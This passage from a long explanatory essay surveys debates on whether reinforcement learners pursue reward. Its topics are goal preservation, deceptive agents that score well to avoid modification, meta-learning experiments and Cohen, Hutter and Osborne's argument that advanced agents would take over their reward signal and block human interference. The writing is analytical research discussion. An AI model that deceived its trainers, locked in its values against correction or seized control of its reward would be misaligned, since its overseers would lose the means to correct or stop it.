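Cannell replied that EfficientZero also has learned values and still doesn't avoid high rewards. Each time it discovers a better plan, it is in the same position as the agent outside the maze, and it would never learn anything if it avoided the updates that follow. He accepted that learned values can diverge from reward, and suggested compulsive habits as a human example, but he saw no reason to think this happens always or at any particular rate.

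Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, but it is not the kind of agent Turner described. It ranks plans by adding up the rewards its model predicts, plus a learned estimate of what comes afterwards, so a predicted reward of 100 counts directly in a plan's favour. It also has no model of its own training, so it could not foresee a change in its values. An agent that ranks plans by raspberries could predict the same reward without counting it in a plan's favour. Over the next fifty days, it might expect fifty raspberries if it stays out of the maze and almost none if it goes in. We cannot tell which kind of agent training will produce just from the agent's ability to foresee reward, and Turner did not claim to know. He wrote that he had given a sufficient condition for an agent to steer around a high reward, but was not sure when, quantitatively, the condition would hold.

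An agent can also avoid a reward without foreseeing anything about its own training. One participant in the debate imagined taking MuZero, a DeepMind program that had mastered chess by planning, and giving it a new reward of 1 for marching its king unprotected toward the enemy pawns. Because MuZero has learned to protect its king, it would hardly ever play such a march or consider one while planning, so the new reward would have almost no effect on its training.

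### An agent built to protect its goals

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent that checks how each new experience would affect what it values. When a reward differs clearly from what the agent's reward model predicted, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores the behaviour of both copies using the original agent's current estimates of reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode.

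In one small grid world, the agent is supposed to push a box upward, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary learner keeps going back to the faulty cell, which moves the box down. The checking agent steps on the cell, predicts that learning from the experience would lead it to push the box down, and discards the experience. In another grid world, a switch makes worthless rocks earn ten times as much reward as diamonds. Across four grid worlds and three simulated movement tasks, the standard learners exploited the faulty reward, while the checking agent did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

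The experiment shows that a goal-preservation mechanism can work. It is much weaker evidence that agents will develop one on their own, since the researchers programmed the check and the standard learners showed nothing similar. Those learners were small and had no understanding of their own training, so we can't infer from them what a more capable agent would do.

The checking agent also needed good values to begin with. Opryshko and colleagues first trained it on experiences that contained no exploits, because otherwise its estimates could not distinguish progress from cheating. For the grid worlds, they built safe versions without the faulty cell or the switch, much like Turner's advice about the crib. For the movement tasks, data from random actions was enough, because such actions rarely set off the exploit. They proved that if the agent's estimates are always within $\epsilon$ of the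 true value, the check will never accept an experience that makes the true result worse by more than $2\epsilon$. If the estimates are badly wrong, this guarantee is weak, and the check can preserve the agent's errors by rejecting experiences that would correct them.

### Byrnes's weaker claim and Christiano's condition

Byrnes defended the idea that an agent can deliberately avoid learning to want reward, but only to support his weaker claim that agents "won't necessarily" try to maximize it. He would also have limited the essay to a class of model-based learners that includes people.

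In Byrnes's version, the agent sees its first few rewards occur together with task completion, so it may come to like the idea of finishing the task, the idea of reward, or some of each. Byrnes thought it complicated and "a bit fraught" to predict which. If the agent likes finishing the task, and by then is clever and largely in control of its situation, it may avoid cases where reward and the task diverge, as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs. It could then go on valuing the task indefinitely, even though it would find, if it explored further, that reward does not match the task perfectly.

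Byrnes was glad that agents might have a way to avoid wireheading, but very unhappy that they might lock in their values before those values were exactly what the programmers wanted. A robot that likes crumpled shapes rather than clean floors has the same reason to avoid being corrected as to avoid wireheading, since either would change its values.

Christiano did not think incomplete exploration could do this much unless reward matched the task perfectly, since an agent encounters its grader's ordinary mistakes without exploring. This is a serious problem for the comparison with drugs, because cocaine is easy to recognise and refuse, while a coding model's faulty tests look like all the others. The model will sometimes write wrong code by mistake, and some of that code will pass, so training will reward it for satisfying the tests without any deliberate exploration. To avoid this, the model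 would have to identify the faulty tests and never make the mistakes they fail to catch. Deliberate avoidance is therefore much more plausible for a large, obvious opportunity, such as taking over the button, than for many small errors by a grader.

Ngo thought Christiano focused too much on where training ends up. An agent may learn goals other than reward before training converges, even if it doesn't deliberately avoid anything. Ngo asked why the optimal policy should be the most important case if training never reaches it.

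It was also somewhat unclear which systems the argument covered. Christiano warned that it would be "a huge caveat" if the argument applied neither to policy gradient methods nor to the model-based control that engineers actually used. Byrnes had defended the argument for model-based agents that learn continually, but Turner's later note excludes such agents. An agent trained by a policy gradient method could still learn to predict its own updates, but the method does not supply the planner that Byrnes's argument relies on.

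### Why a deceptive agent would eat the blueberry

An older argument also starts with an agent that wants to preserve its goal, but leads to the opposite prediction. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and a companion post on deception, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed that a network with a goal of its own might come to understand what the training program scores, and realise that the program will modify it if it scores badly. A network that wants to keep its goal then has a reason to score well, so by this reasoning the agent that likes raspberries should eat the blueberry.

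A commenter noticed the conflict and asked whether the two predictions applied to different situations. Byrnes thought they did. He took the 2019 account to be mostly about model-free learning with an update at the end of each episode, which he compared to evolution. His own argument was mostly about model-based agents that learn continually, as people do within a lifetime.

To compare this with evolution, suppose a creature has a gene for wanting raspberries to be eaten. It could spend its life eating raspberries, but more would be eaten if it had as many descendants as possible, since many of them would inherit the gene and eat raspberries too. Selection acts on the whole creature, so anything that helps it reproduce also spreads its goal. Taking an addictive drug is different for a person who wants raspberries eaten, because the drug changes their brain and they may stop caring about raspberries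 altogether.

Temporal-difference learning is an example of the second case. The program adjusts the agent's value estimates after each step, so its estimate of blueberries' value rises soon after it eats the blueberry. If the agent ranks its plans by these estimates, its goal has changed. When the update comes at the end of the episode instead, the agent's weights stay fixed while it acts. It can reason that eating the blueberry will help it get raspberries in the long run, and the update will then strengthen whatever produced the high score, possibly including that reasoning.

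Another commenter put the distinction more generally. If training selects whole policies, each policy should get as much reward as it can, but if training strengthens particular parts of a policy, an agent should earn reward only for doing things it values, even if its total is lower. The same commenter half-seriously suggested training an agent with both kinds of update and telling it which kind each episode used. If the agent consistently scored higher with one kind, that would show it could reason about its own training.

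The timing of updates does not fully determine whether an agent can protect its goal. Evolution copies a successful creature's genes largely intact, but a policy gradient method changes all of a network's weights at once, even when it waits until the end of an episode. Suppose the agent eats the blueberry for the sake of its raspberries. The update may strengthen the reasoning about raspberries, but it will also strengthen any direct link between seeing a blueberry and eating it. After enough episodes, the agent may eat blueberries out of habit or because it likes them, and its plan to protect its goal will have failed. The 2019 prediction therefore also assumes that training strengthens the agent's reasoning about its goal and does not gradually replace it.

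Developers can see that something is wrong with the agent that avoids blueberries, because it scores badly on the maze, and they can then make it explore. They would not notice a problem with the deceptive agent from its score, which is perfect.

### Do people pursue reward?

People were the main evidence for goal preservation in 2022, and the participants disagreed about how to describe them. Turner believed that people acquire their values through reinforcement learning in the brain, come to care about things like dogs, and avoid wireheading because the person they would become would no longer care about dogs. He did not think they needed to know anything about the brain's reward system to do this. Long before anyone knew about that system, people had noticed that indulging a vice makes one more likely to indulge it again. Turner also acknowledged that some people care strongly about reward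 for its own sake, and he called this the best remaining evidence that an AI might do so.

Byrnes has a similar picture with more parts. He thinks the brain contains a model of the world that learns by prediction, a system that learns from reward, and circuits that do not learn, such as the brainstem circuits that regulate the heart. He believes that the brain's reward function, which involves hunger, sex, friendship and other things, has an outsized influence on what people want. He calls this a conjecture and is sure that some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would strongly object.

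Christiano doubted that all human desires come from reinforcement learning, because he thought the theory fit poorly with the details of people's fear of death and their wish for their children to succeed. He also argued that it would be surprising if evolution, selecting minds for fitness, had produced something that reinforcement learning describes completely. If he is right, people's indifference to reward may come from parts of their minds that reinforcement learning did not shape, which would make it weak evidence about a network that developers train on reward. Turner answered that complicated behaviour does not require a complicated learning process, since GPT-3 is far more complex than the procedure that trained it. That is true, but it shows only that a simple process could have produced human desires.

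Seth Herd, whose neuroscience research dealt largely with dopamine, took a third view in a later discussion. He thinks people do pursue reward but are bad at it. He says that someone making an important decision imagines a few striking outcomes and roughly averages how rewarding each seems. He uses this to explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine: the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs all the pleasant experiences the machine would provide. Herd expects people who reason better, and capable AI systems that plan with a model, to pursue reward more strictly. He acknowledged that his answer rested on theory rather than experiments.

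The fact that people avoid cocaine does not help decide between these views, though Turner and Byrnes both relied on it. Addiction usually makes people miserable, so someone who cared only about lifetime reward would also have good reason to avoid it. Hutter had made the same point about AIXI. The experience machine is a better test because it supposedly provides reward safely for life, but Herd can treat any refusal as a miscalculation. His view can still be tested, because he predicts that people should become more willing to enter the machine as they get better at estimating its reward. If Turner is right, better foresight should make people who care about their families more determined to stay out.

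## Agents that plan and agents that learn to learn

Turner had always accepted that AIXI pursues reward, but he denied that trained systems turn into AIXI. When a commenter later offered AIXI as an architecture that directly optimizes reward, Turner replied that nobody had really produced such an architecture. Even the computable version uses computing power so inefficiently that it would not get much reward in practice.

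Many systems fall between AIXI and a policy that never plans. Some real programs search through possible futures before they act, and others learn to adapt without further training. People have used both kinds as counterexamples to Turner's essay.

### How far the essay reaches

Turner's September 2023 note limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. This could mean that its conclusion fails for agents that plan, or just that he had not analysed them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, read it the first way. During an argument about whether planning agents outperform others, Branwen quoted an earlier comment by Turner that certain algorithms "do optimize the reward". Turner answered that he had been talking about two specific algorithms, very different from the ones under discussion. He wrote that he had analysed only the model-free case in the essay, but that its lesson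 was not limited to that case.

Turner classifies a planning system by the source of most of its "optimization power". If the source is an explicit search for reward, as in AIXI, the system optimizes reward. If it is a learned way of judging situations, the system may pursue something else that correlated with reward in training. Turner put DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero in the second group, and Branwen put it in the first.

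### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a program that starts from random play, knows only the rules, and learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the game's result, $v$.

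The program explores a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line of play at a time, rather than simply playing the move the network rates highest. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the way. After hundreds of simulations, the program tends to play the move it explored most.

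When the game ends, the rules give a result $z$ of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The training program then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities the search produced, so the network learns to choose in one step roughly what the search chose after many. The last term, scaled by a constant $c$, keeps the weights small.

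Reward therefore shapes the network during training, through $z$. It can also affect a move directly. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), AlphaZero's search uses the true result instead of the network's estimate whenever a simulated game ends.

Suppose AlphaZero is evaluating a move that captures a queen. The network rates the resulting position at 0.6, which is promising. But in the next nine simulations, the capture allows a forced checkmate, and each returns −1. The average is now (0.6 − 9)/10 = −0.84, and the search turns to other moves. If the checkmate had been too deep for the search to reach, the program would have relied only on the network's estimates and might have taken the queen.

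### Does AlphaZero pursue reward?

Branwen argued that a long enough search would cover the whole game tree, so every line would end in a true result and the network's mistakes would no longer affect the outcome. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* supports the mathematical part of this argument, since it describes this kind of search as converging on optimal play in the limit. Branwen compared the network to a cache, which stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, but doesn't change what the program computes.

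Branwen also pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead, and take large risks when they are behind. This makes sense if they are maximizing the chance of winning, because the reward does not depend on the margin. A program that had come to value captured pieces would play differently.

Turner replied that training an evaluator on reward and then searching with it does not make the whole system care about reward. It might instead care about "some historical reinforcement correlate, like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". The sacrifices are good evidence that the system does not care about capturing pieces, but they are no evidence against it caring about winning, because in chess and Go winning and getting the reward are the same event.

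To separate the two descriptions, suppose engineers edit the rules inside the search after training so that being checkmated counts as 1 and giving checkmate counts as −1, but leave the network unchanged. In the opening, almost no simulation would reach the end of a game, so AlphaZero would keep building strong positions, as Turner's description suggests. Near the end, the search would find checkmates and score them by the new rule, and AlphaZero would probably start trying to get checkmated, which fits Branwen's description. With unlimited search, the new rule would determine every move, but no computer can search all of chess.

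Turner's criterion depends on how much the search contributes to the program's play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured this for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, by having the network play the move it rated most probable, without search. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, the network alone scored 3,055 and the full program 5,185. The network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which scored 3,144. So Turner had some basis for writing that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its search. One participant in the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* put the chess network alone at the level of an International Master, but gave no source.

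Search still makes an enormous difference. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of the time, so a lead of 2,130 points implies odds of more than 100,000 to one. But these ratings don't show how much of the optimization comes from search. The full program uses the network to select which moves to search and to evaluate the resulting positions, and the network learned its moves by imitating earlier searches. Switching off search during the game therefore doesn't remove the effect of the searches used in training.

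AlphaGo Zero's search also relied less on actual game results than the original AlphaGo's, which judged positions partly by playing quick games from them to the end. One commenter cited these playouts as evidence that AlphaZero optimizes actual reward as well as predicted reward, but AlphaGo Zero had dropped them, and AlphaZero didn't use them either. Except when their search reaches the end of a game, both programs evaluate positions using only the network.

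### When the planner must learn the rules

A chess program can be given the exact rules of the game, but a robot in an office has to learn how the world responds to its actions. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans using a learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero's three learned functions. The first turns observations into an internal state, the second predicts the reward and the next state after an action, and the third suggests actions and estimates a state's value. MuZero then searches through the predicted states.

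This weakens the argument from unlimited search. MuZero does not use the true result even at the end of a simulated game, so a longer search brings it closer to the best plan according to its own model, which may be wrong. DeepMind's researchers varied the length of the search and found that in Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari games it improved only up to 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, and then got slightly worse. They thought the Atari model was probably less accurate.

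A trash robot built like MuZero would choose actions by predicted reward, which comes closer to pursuing reward than anything a REINFORCE policy does. But because trash in the bin and button presses always occurred together in training, its reward predictor might learn to predict reward from either one. If it learned to use trash in the bin, the robot could plan very well and still ignore an unguarded button. A single learned predictor may settle on one explanation of reward, whereas AIXI would keep giving weight to both.

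So planning with predicted reward does not guarantee that an agent will find every way to get reward. But planning, unlike a habit, can respond to a better prediction immediately. If the robot's predictor later learned that the button alone was enough, the search could lead the robot to press it before any training had strengthened that action.

### A memory changes the result

Branwen's stronger objection applies to the methods the essay covers. A model-free method such as REINFORCE does no planning, but it can train a network that itself learns or plans, which researchers call meta-learning. Branwen argued that the essay's thesis therefore fails "even in the model-free policy gradient setting", because the learned procedure may pursue reward even though the method that trained it does not.

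Branwen's example is a bandit, a game named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two arms. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 on 90 per cent of pulls and the right arm on 10 per cent, and that the two sometimes swap. Training with REINFORCE gives a network with no inputs and no memory a strong preference for the left arm. If engineers then freeze the weights and the arms swap, the network will keep pulling left forever, because it learned an action and has no way to detect that the action is now rewarded less often.

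Further training would correct this, but slowly. If a single adjustable score sets the network's probability of picking left, that probability starts at 99 per cent, and the learning rate is 0.1, the network needs about 1,350 pulls to get back to an even choice, ignoring chance variation. When the arms swap again, it has to unlearn the new preference too.

A recurrent network has a memory because it carries an internal state from one step to the next. Engineers can show such a network the result of each pull and train it with the same method, over many games in which the arms swap. After training, with its weights frozen, the network can switch arms after a few unrewarded pulls of the old one.

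Bayes' rule gives the best time to do so. As an illustration, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the arms have just swapped. A failure is nine times as likely if they have swapped, because the old arm now fails 90 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. After $n$ failures in a row, the odds of a swap are

$$\frac{P(\text{swap})}{P(\text{no swap})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 9^{n}$$

The probability of a swap is 8 per cent after one failure, 45 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. A swap is therefore more likely than not after the third failure, and the player should then try the other arm. Branwen imagined a network that changes after about five failures, which would suit a game with much rarer swaps, where the prior chance is around one in 20,000.

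Branwen thinks such a network has learned a Bayesian model of the game and uses it to maximize reward, much as AlphaZero uses its search. But the network's behaviour alone does not show this, because a fixed rule such as "change arms after three failures in a row" can make nearly the same choices and would do almost as well without modelling anything. Branwen made a similar point when he suggested that engineers could replace the trained network with a one-line rule that adds up recent rewards and decides whether to change arms.

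### What trained networks have done

DeepMind researchers had already tested networks of this kind in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). They trained small recurrent networks with a model-free policy gradient method that uses a learned baseline. At each step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward. In the first experiment, it trained on 20,000 games, each with 100 pulls on two arms whose payout rates were set at random for that game. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games. It did better than two standard algorithms designed for such problems, but worse than the Gittins index, the best possible strategy.

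In another experiment, which resembles Branwen's example more closely, the payout rates changed quickly in some games and slowly in others, and the network received no signal of which kind it was playing. With its weights frozen, it adapted faster in the games that changed quickly, so it had learned during training to adjust how fast it learns.

The networks could also give up reward now to get more later. In a game with eleven arms, one arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but the exact amount identified the arm that gave 5. On the first pull, the revealing arm gave 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. The trained network pulled the revealing arm once and then the best arm every time. Over five pulls this earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until finding the best one. A policy that just repeated whatever had given high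 reward would not start with the arm that gave the least, although a fixed routine of checking the revealing arm first would earn just as much.

Wang and colleagues looked for planning more directly with a task from neuroscience. The network chose between two actions, A and B. A usually led to one place and B to another, but a quarter of the time each led to the other's usual place. Suppose the network chose A, ended up in B's usual place, and found a reward there. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions will choose A again, while one that knows how the actions work will switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the reward. The network switched to B. *Been There, Done That* (2018), which built on this work, called this a remarkable result for a network trained by a purely model-free method.

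Wang and colleagues cautioned that other interpretations were possible. The chances of reaching each place stayed the same throughout training, so a network could do well by learning to choose B after a reward in the place B usually leads to. That rule uses the structure of the task but doesn't require looking ahead. The experiment does show that a network's behaviour need not resemble the method that trained it, just as evolution does not plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go. This is the most important part of Branwen's objection, which was that an algorithm's failure to optimize reward does not imply that all the systems it trains also fail to do so.

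The learned procedures had limits that AIXI would not have. Wang and colleagues trained networks on games in which one arm's payout rate always mirrored the other's, and these networks did worse when the two rates were independent. Training had built this link into the way the networks learned, whereas AIXI would eventually have learned that the arms were unrelated.

### Is pursuing a visible reward the same as wanting reward?

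These networks are a harder case for Turner than the maze agents in earlier experiments. The maze agents could head for a corner because the cheese had always been there in training, but meta-learning experiments deliberately remove such regularities. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, each game gave the network a new pair of unfamiliar pictures. Choosing one always earned 1, and choosing the other always earned −1. The successful networks guessed on the first try and then always chose the rewarded picture, even when the researchers froze the weights and used pictures that had never appeared in training. A fixed preference for some colour or shape could not explain this, because reward was the only guide that worked in every game.

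Training did not always produce this ability. In the best configuration, 43 per cent of runs reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26 per cent for a simpler network. Branwen similarly argued that the outcome depends on the network, the data, the computing power and the length of training.

When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input in the bandit games, the networks did no better than chance. In a bandit, past rewards are the only information about which arm is better. A network that aimed to find the better arm for some reason other than reward would also have to guess without them, so the result is not evidence that reward was the networks' goal.

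Turner's pizza test is hard to apply here because a bandit has no task apart from getting reward. Branwen remarked that not even Turner would deny that reward is the target in a bandit. One could still distinguish the number the network receives as input from the number the training program uses, though in Wang and colleagues' experiments the same number served both purposes. Suppose that after training, engineers add a third arm that always gives the network a 1 while the training program logs a 0. A network that had learned to follow the input number would probably settle on this arm, pursuing an input as Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box. If the engineers added the same arm during training, the program would log a 0 for each pull, and the updates would train the network to avoid it.

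So meta-learning can produce a network that pursues a reward it observes, including in a way that looks like wireheading. This contradicts any reading of the essay on which policy gradient methods never produce such a network, but it does not show that a network will pursue a reward it never sees. A chatbot usually gets no score during a conversation, and the trash robot sees the button pressed only if the person is in view. To learn the same kind of procedure, these systems would have to infer the reward from something else. Branwen expected that networks could do this too. If a sign showed which arm was currently giving rewards, training would teach the network to read it, and the network could then change arms without a single failure.

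Branwen also applied the argument to language models, reasoning that they learn from text written by people, who plan. He considered model-free policy gradients a narrow and largely obsolete class, and thought the essay had misled readers about the systems that matter. But a former CHAI researcher, commenting on Turner's 2024 memo, wrote that nearly everyone was using variants of policy gradients to train the leading language models. Both can be right about the models, since a policy gradient method can start from a network that can already plan. In that case, one can infer little from the method's name about what the trained model will pursue.

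### Researchers who select for reward

In 2023, a LessWrong contributor accepted a weaker version of Turner's claim, that current training methods do not necessarily produce systems that act to maximize reward. But the contributor argued that the people who design those methods do want systems that maximize a reward function. They compare methods by their scores, how much data and computing power they need, and how many different tasks they can handle. If methods that produce reward maximizers do better on these measures, researchers will adopt them, regardless of whether REINFORCE produces reward maximizers.

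The contributor's example was Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on experience simulated with that model. Dreamer's designers had worked hard to make agents that score well in many settings, while Langosco and colleagues had wanted an ordinary algorithm good enough to produce agents to study. The contributor therefore guessed that a Dreamer agent trained in the cheese maze would look more like a reward maximizer than theirs did.

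Turner agreed that the fact about researchers was worth pointing out. He recalled considering it before and concluding that the pressure people apply was "probably insufficient to actually produce policies which care about reward". He was interested in a bet about Dreamer but wanted to read more about the method first.

The cheese maze is a poor test of the contributor's idea. Because the cheese is always in the corner, an agent earns the same score whether it seeks the cheese or the corner, so a better training method would not favor seeking the cheese. Dreamer might learn faster and still learn to go to the corner. It also uses its model to train the policy, but the finished policy acts without searching ahead, so the agent has no explicit search for reward that could correct the mistake.

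Researchers' interest in general methods strengthens the argument. An agent that must succeed in many unfamiliar games, with different goals and no fixed landmarks, can't rely on corners or colours. Wang and colleagues' picture task was of this kind and favoured networks that used reward itself as a guide. Researchers who keep choosing methods for their performance on such tasks could select for agents that work out what earns reward, even if they never decide to build a reward-seeking agent.

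## The formal argument that advanced agents will take over their reward

An agent trying to work out what earns reward may find two explanations that fit everything it has seen. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) builds an argument on this ambiguity. Michael Cohen was then a doctoral student at Oxford, and Marcus Hutter invented AIXI. The paper is the most careful defence of the older view that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, because its agent starts out unsure what its reward depends on, finds out by experiment, and then takes control of the reward signal.

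### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that he uses the box to assume away the problem of a badly chosen reward. The agent still goes wrong even though the number tracks exactly what people want.

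After some time, the agent can use its past rewards to infer what determines them. Reward could equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, which is the proximal model. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward perfectly, so the agent's experience gives it no reason to prefer the distal model, which its makers intended.

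An experiment can distinguish the two models. While the box shows 0.6, the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward is 1, because the agent gets its reward from what the camera sees, and this refutes the distal model. The opposite result cannot occur, since the box affects the reward only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe the general problem as telling a message from what it refers to. If people send a reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

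From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number the camera records. Taping up a sheet of paper would work only until somebody noticed and switched the agent off, a poor result for an agent that plans far ahead. Cohen gave the same answer when an interviewer asked why the agent would not just edit its own memory. To keep the reward at 1, the agent has to prevent anyone from interfering. Even then, raising the chance of permanent success from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent would be an improvement. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter wrote that such an agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. They concluded that it would leave no energy for people to live on.

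### The six assumptions

Cohen restated the paper's numbered assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition. The right-hand column below shows where the argument depends on an agent that already aims at its reward.

| | Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Does it involve an aim at reward? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does | Not as worded, but yes as Cohen later explained it |
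| 2 | It will probably weigh the costs and benefits of learning, and act rationally on the result | Yes, because the argument counts costs and benefits in reward |
| 3 | It will probably not have a strong initial bias against the proximal model | Yes, because the two models are rival accounts of what to maximize |
| 4 | It can test the two models cheaply | Yes, because the cost is lost reward |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | No |
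| 6 | It will probably beat a weaker player at any game it is possible to win | No |

The first four assumptions are meant to show that the agent would want to take power from people, and assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether it could. A numerical example shows how the first four work together. Suppose the agent expects to act for a million steps. Honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step under either model, and control of the camera would yield 1 per step if the proximal model is right. The agent gives that model a probability of only 1 per cent. Testing it means giving up one step's reward, 0.6, for a 1 per cent chance of an extra 0.4 at nearly every later step, which is worth about 4,000. The agent should therefore run the test. It should not run the test if it cares only about its next five rewards, since that chance is then worth 0.016, or if it gives the proximal model one chance in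 a billion, which makes the test worth 0.0004.

Cohen accepts that the argument will not apply to some agents because they violate its assumptions. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet records its wins, so Assumption 3 fails. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so Cohen expects it to take the proximal model seriously. Short-sighted agents violate Assumption 4. Cohen had also designed a pessimistic agent that violates Assumption 2 because it expects anything new to turn out badly.

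He later noticed that the argument requires a test to be possible, but an agent that no longer sees its reward cannot run one. Cohen put this under Assumption 4 by treating an impossible test as infinitely expensive, and admitted that he could have explained it more clearly. A capable agent in this position would hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it, while also spending vast resources on making the world better. This exception could cover many systems, including the trash robot after its sale, when nobody presses a button any more, though Cohen thought most developers would want their agents to keep learning from reward after release.

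### The monk and the drug

In the forum discussion of Cohen's essay, one commenter accepted that an advanced agent would think of the proximal model, but denied that this determines what the agent will do. A monk may realise that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation, yet refuse it because taking it would redirect the monk's goals toward the drug.

This objection matters to the numerical example because every quantity in it is an amount of reward. A robot that wants a clean floor could give both models the same probabilities and gain nothing from the test, because neither result would change how it cleans.

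Cohen replied that the commenter had misread Assumption 1. The assumption is that the agent *will* form good hypotheses about its environment, not just that it could, and the environment includes whatever produces the reward. An agent that satisfies the assumption is therefore already investigating where its reward comes from. Cohen regretted not having made this clear. His reply answers the objection about the monk, but only by making the disputed motive part of the first assumption.

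He also argued that the agent's deeper reasons do not matter. Someone can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested for trying to enter the White House without knowing why he wanted to go in. Likewise, an agent that pursues its score because it enjoys games is still pursuing its score, so the argument applies. But the reason does matter when the agent can get the score without the enjoyment. A player who enjoys games would have no use for a display frozen at 1, just as a visitor who wanted to meet the president might turn back on hearing that he was away.

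Cohen bases his case that advanced agents will satisfy Assumption 1 on what good performance requires. His example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what earns points, and then do that. Critics said people do this by starting with ideas about what counts as success and revising them. Cohen answered that if reward is the measure of success, this is the same as deliberately optimizing reward. He saw no reason for an agent to use such an effective strategy only in video games. In the interview, he asked whether an agent could really get far more reward than any person without trying to.

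Wang and colleagues' picture task supports the first step, since their networks learned to use an observed reward as a guide to pictures they had never seen. Extending this result to the camera is harder, because training may not distinguish between the two goals. If no game in training let the agent tamper with the score display, an agent that wants to win and an agent that wants a high reading get the same reward, so training favours neither.

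Cohen also answered this when the interviewer compared training with evolution. Evolution can test a trait only by having real people live with it, and sperm banks are too recent for people to have adapted to them. A training program with a good model of the world can test a policy on imagined situations, including ones where a goal that used to go along with reward no longer does. It could then correct the policy before any such situation arose. This would break some of the correlations Turner relies on, provided that the model correctly predicts the reward from tampering and that developers train on imagined data, which REINFORCE and PPO do not do by themselves.

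Cohen suspected that part of the disagreement was about words. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while someone else would say that it just wants to win. He thought the two descriptions were equivalent as long as the program was fully convinced that reward comes from winning, and preferred his own because it shows how strong a bias the program needs. On this view, Turner's trash robot is a reward maximizer that violates Assumption 3.

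But the two descriptions predict different behaviour after an accident. Suppose a draught blows a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. A reward maximizer that was almost certain of the distal model has seen evidence against that model and will turn its attention to the camera. An agent that wants the world to be good learns the same fact about its reward and moves the paper so it can read the box again.

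The argument therefore shows that if an agent ranks its plans by expected reward, continues to see that reward, looks far ahead and considers different explanations of where reward comes from, it has good reason to take control of the reward signal as soon as it can. Choosing a better reward will not prevent this, and neither will starting the agent off with the right idea of what the reward is for. Ring and Orseau gave their agent a delusion box and a goal defined by its inputs, whereas Cohen and colleagues show how an agent could arrive at such a goal by investigating what its reward depends on. Turner denies the premise that training produces an agent that ranks its plans by expected reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* calls any reasoning from that premise "suspect until otherwise supported". The video game argument is an attempt to support the premise, but it faces the same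 difficulty about ties as other arguments from selection.

The commenter who described the monk was not sure that the two sides disagreed about whether agents would intervene. Pope had expected the trash robot to want control of its button to protect its values. A robot with that motive would lock the button away and go back to cleaning the floor, while a reward maximizer would hold the button down forever. In both cases, the owner would lose the means of correcting the robot.

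### Bengio's slide

Yoshua Bengio supported Cohen's paper in his December 2023 keynote, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, at a workshop in New Orleans. He encouraged the audience to read the paper and gave the example of an AI that gets reward when people press a key. The AI might take control of the keyboard, and would then not want anyone to find out or stop it.

An audience member objected that an AI could treat the key press only as evidence of what a person wants, in which case seizing the keyboard would destroy its only source of evidence. Bengio replied that, by Cohen's argument, even an agent that reasons carefully about evidence might settle on the wrong hypothesis.

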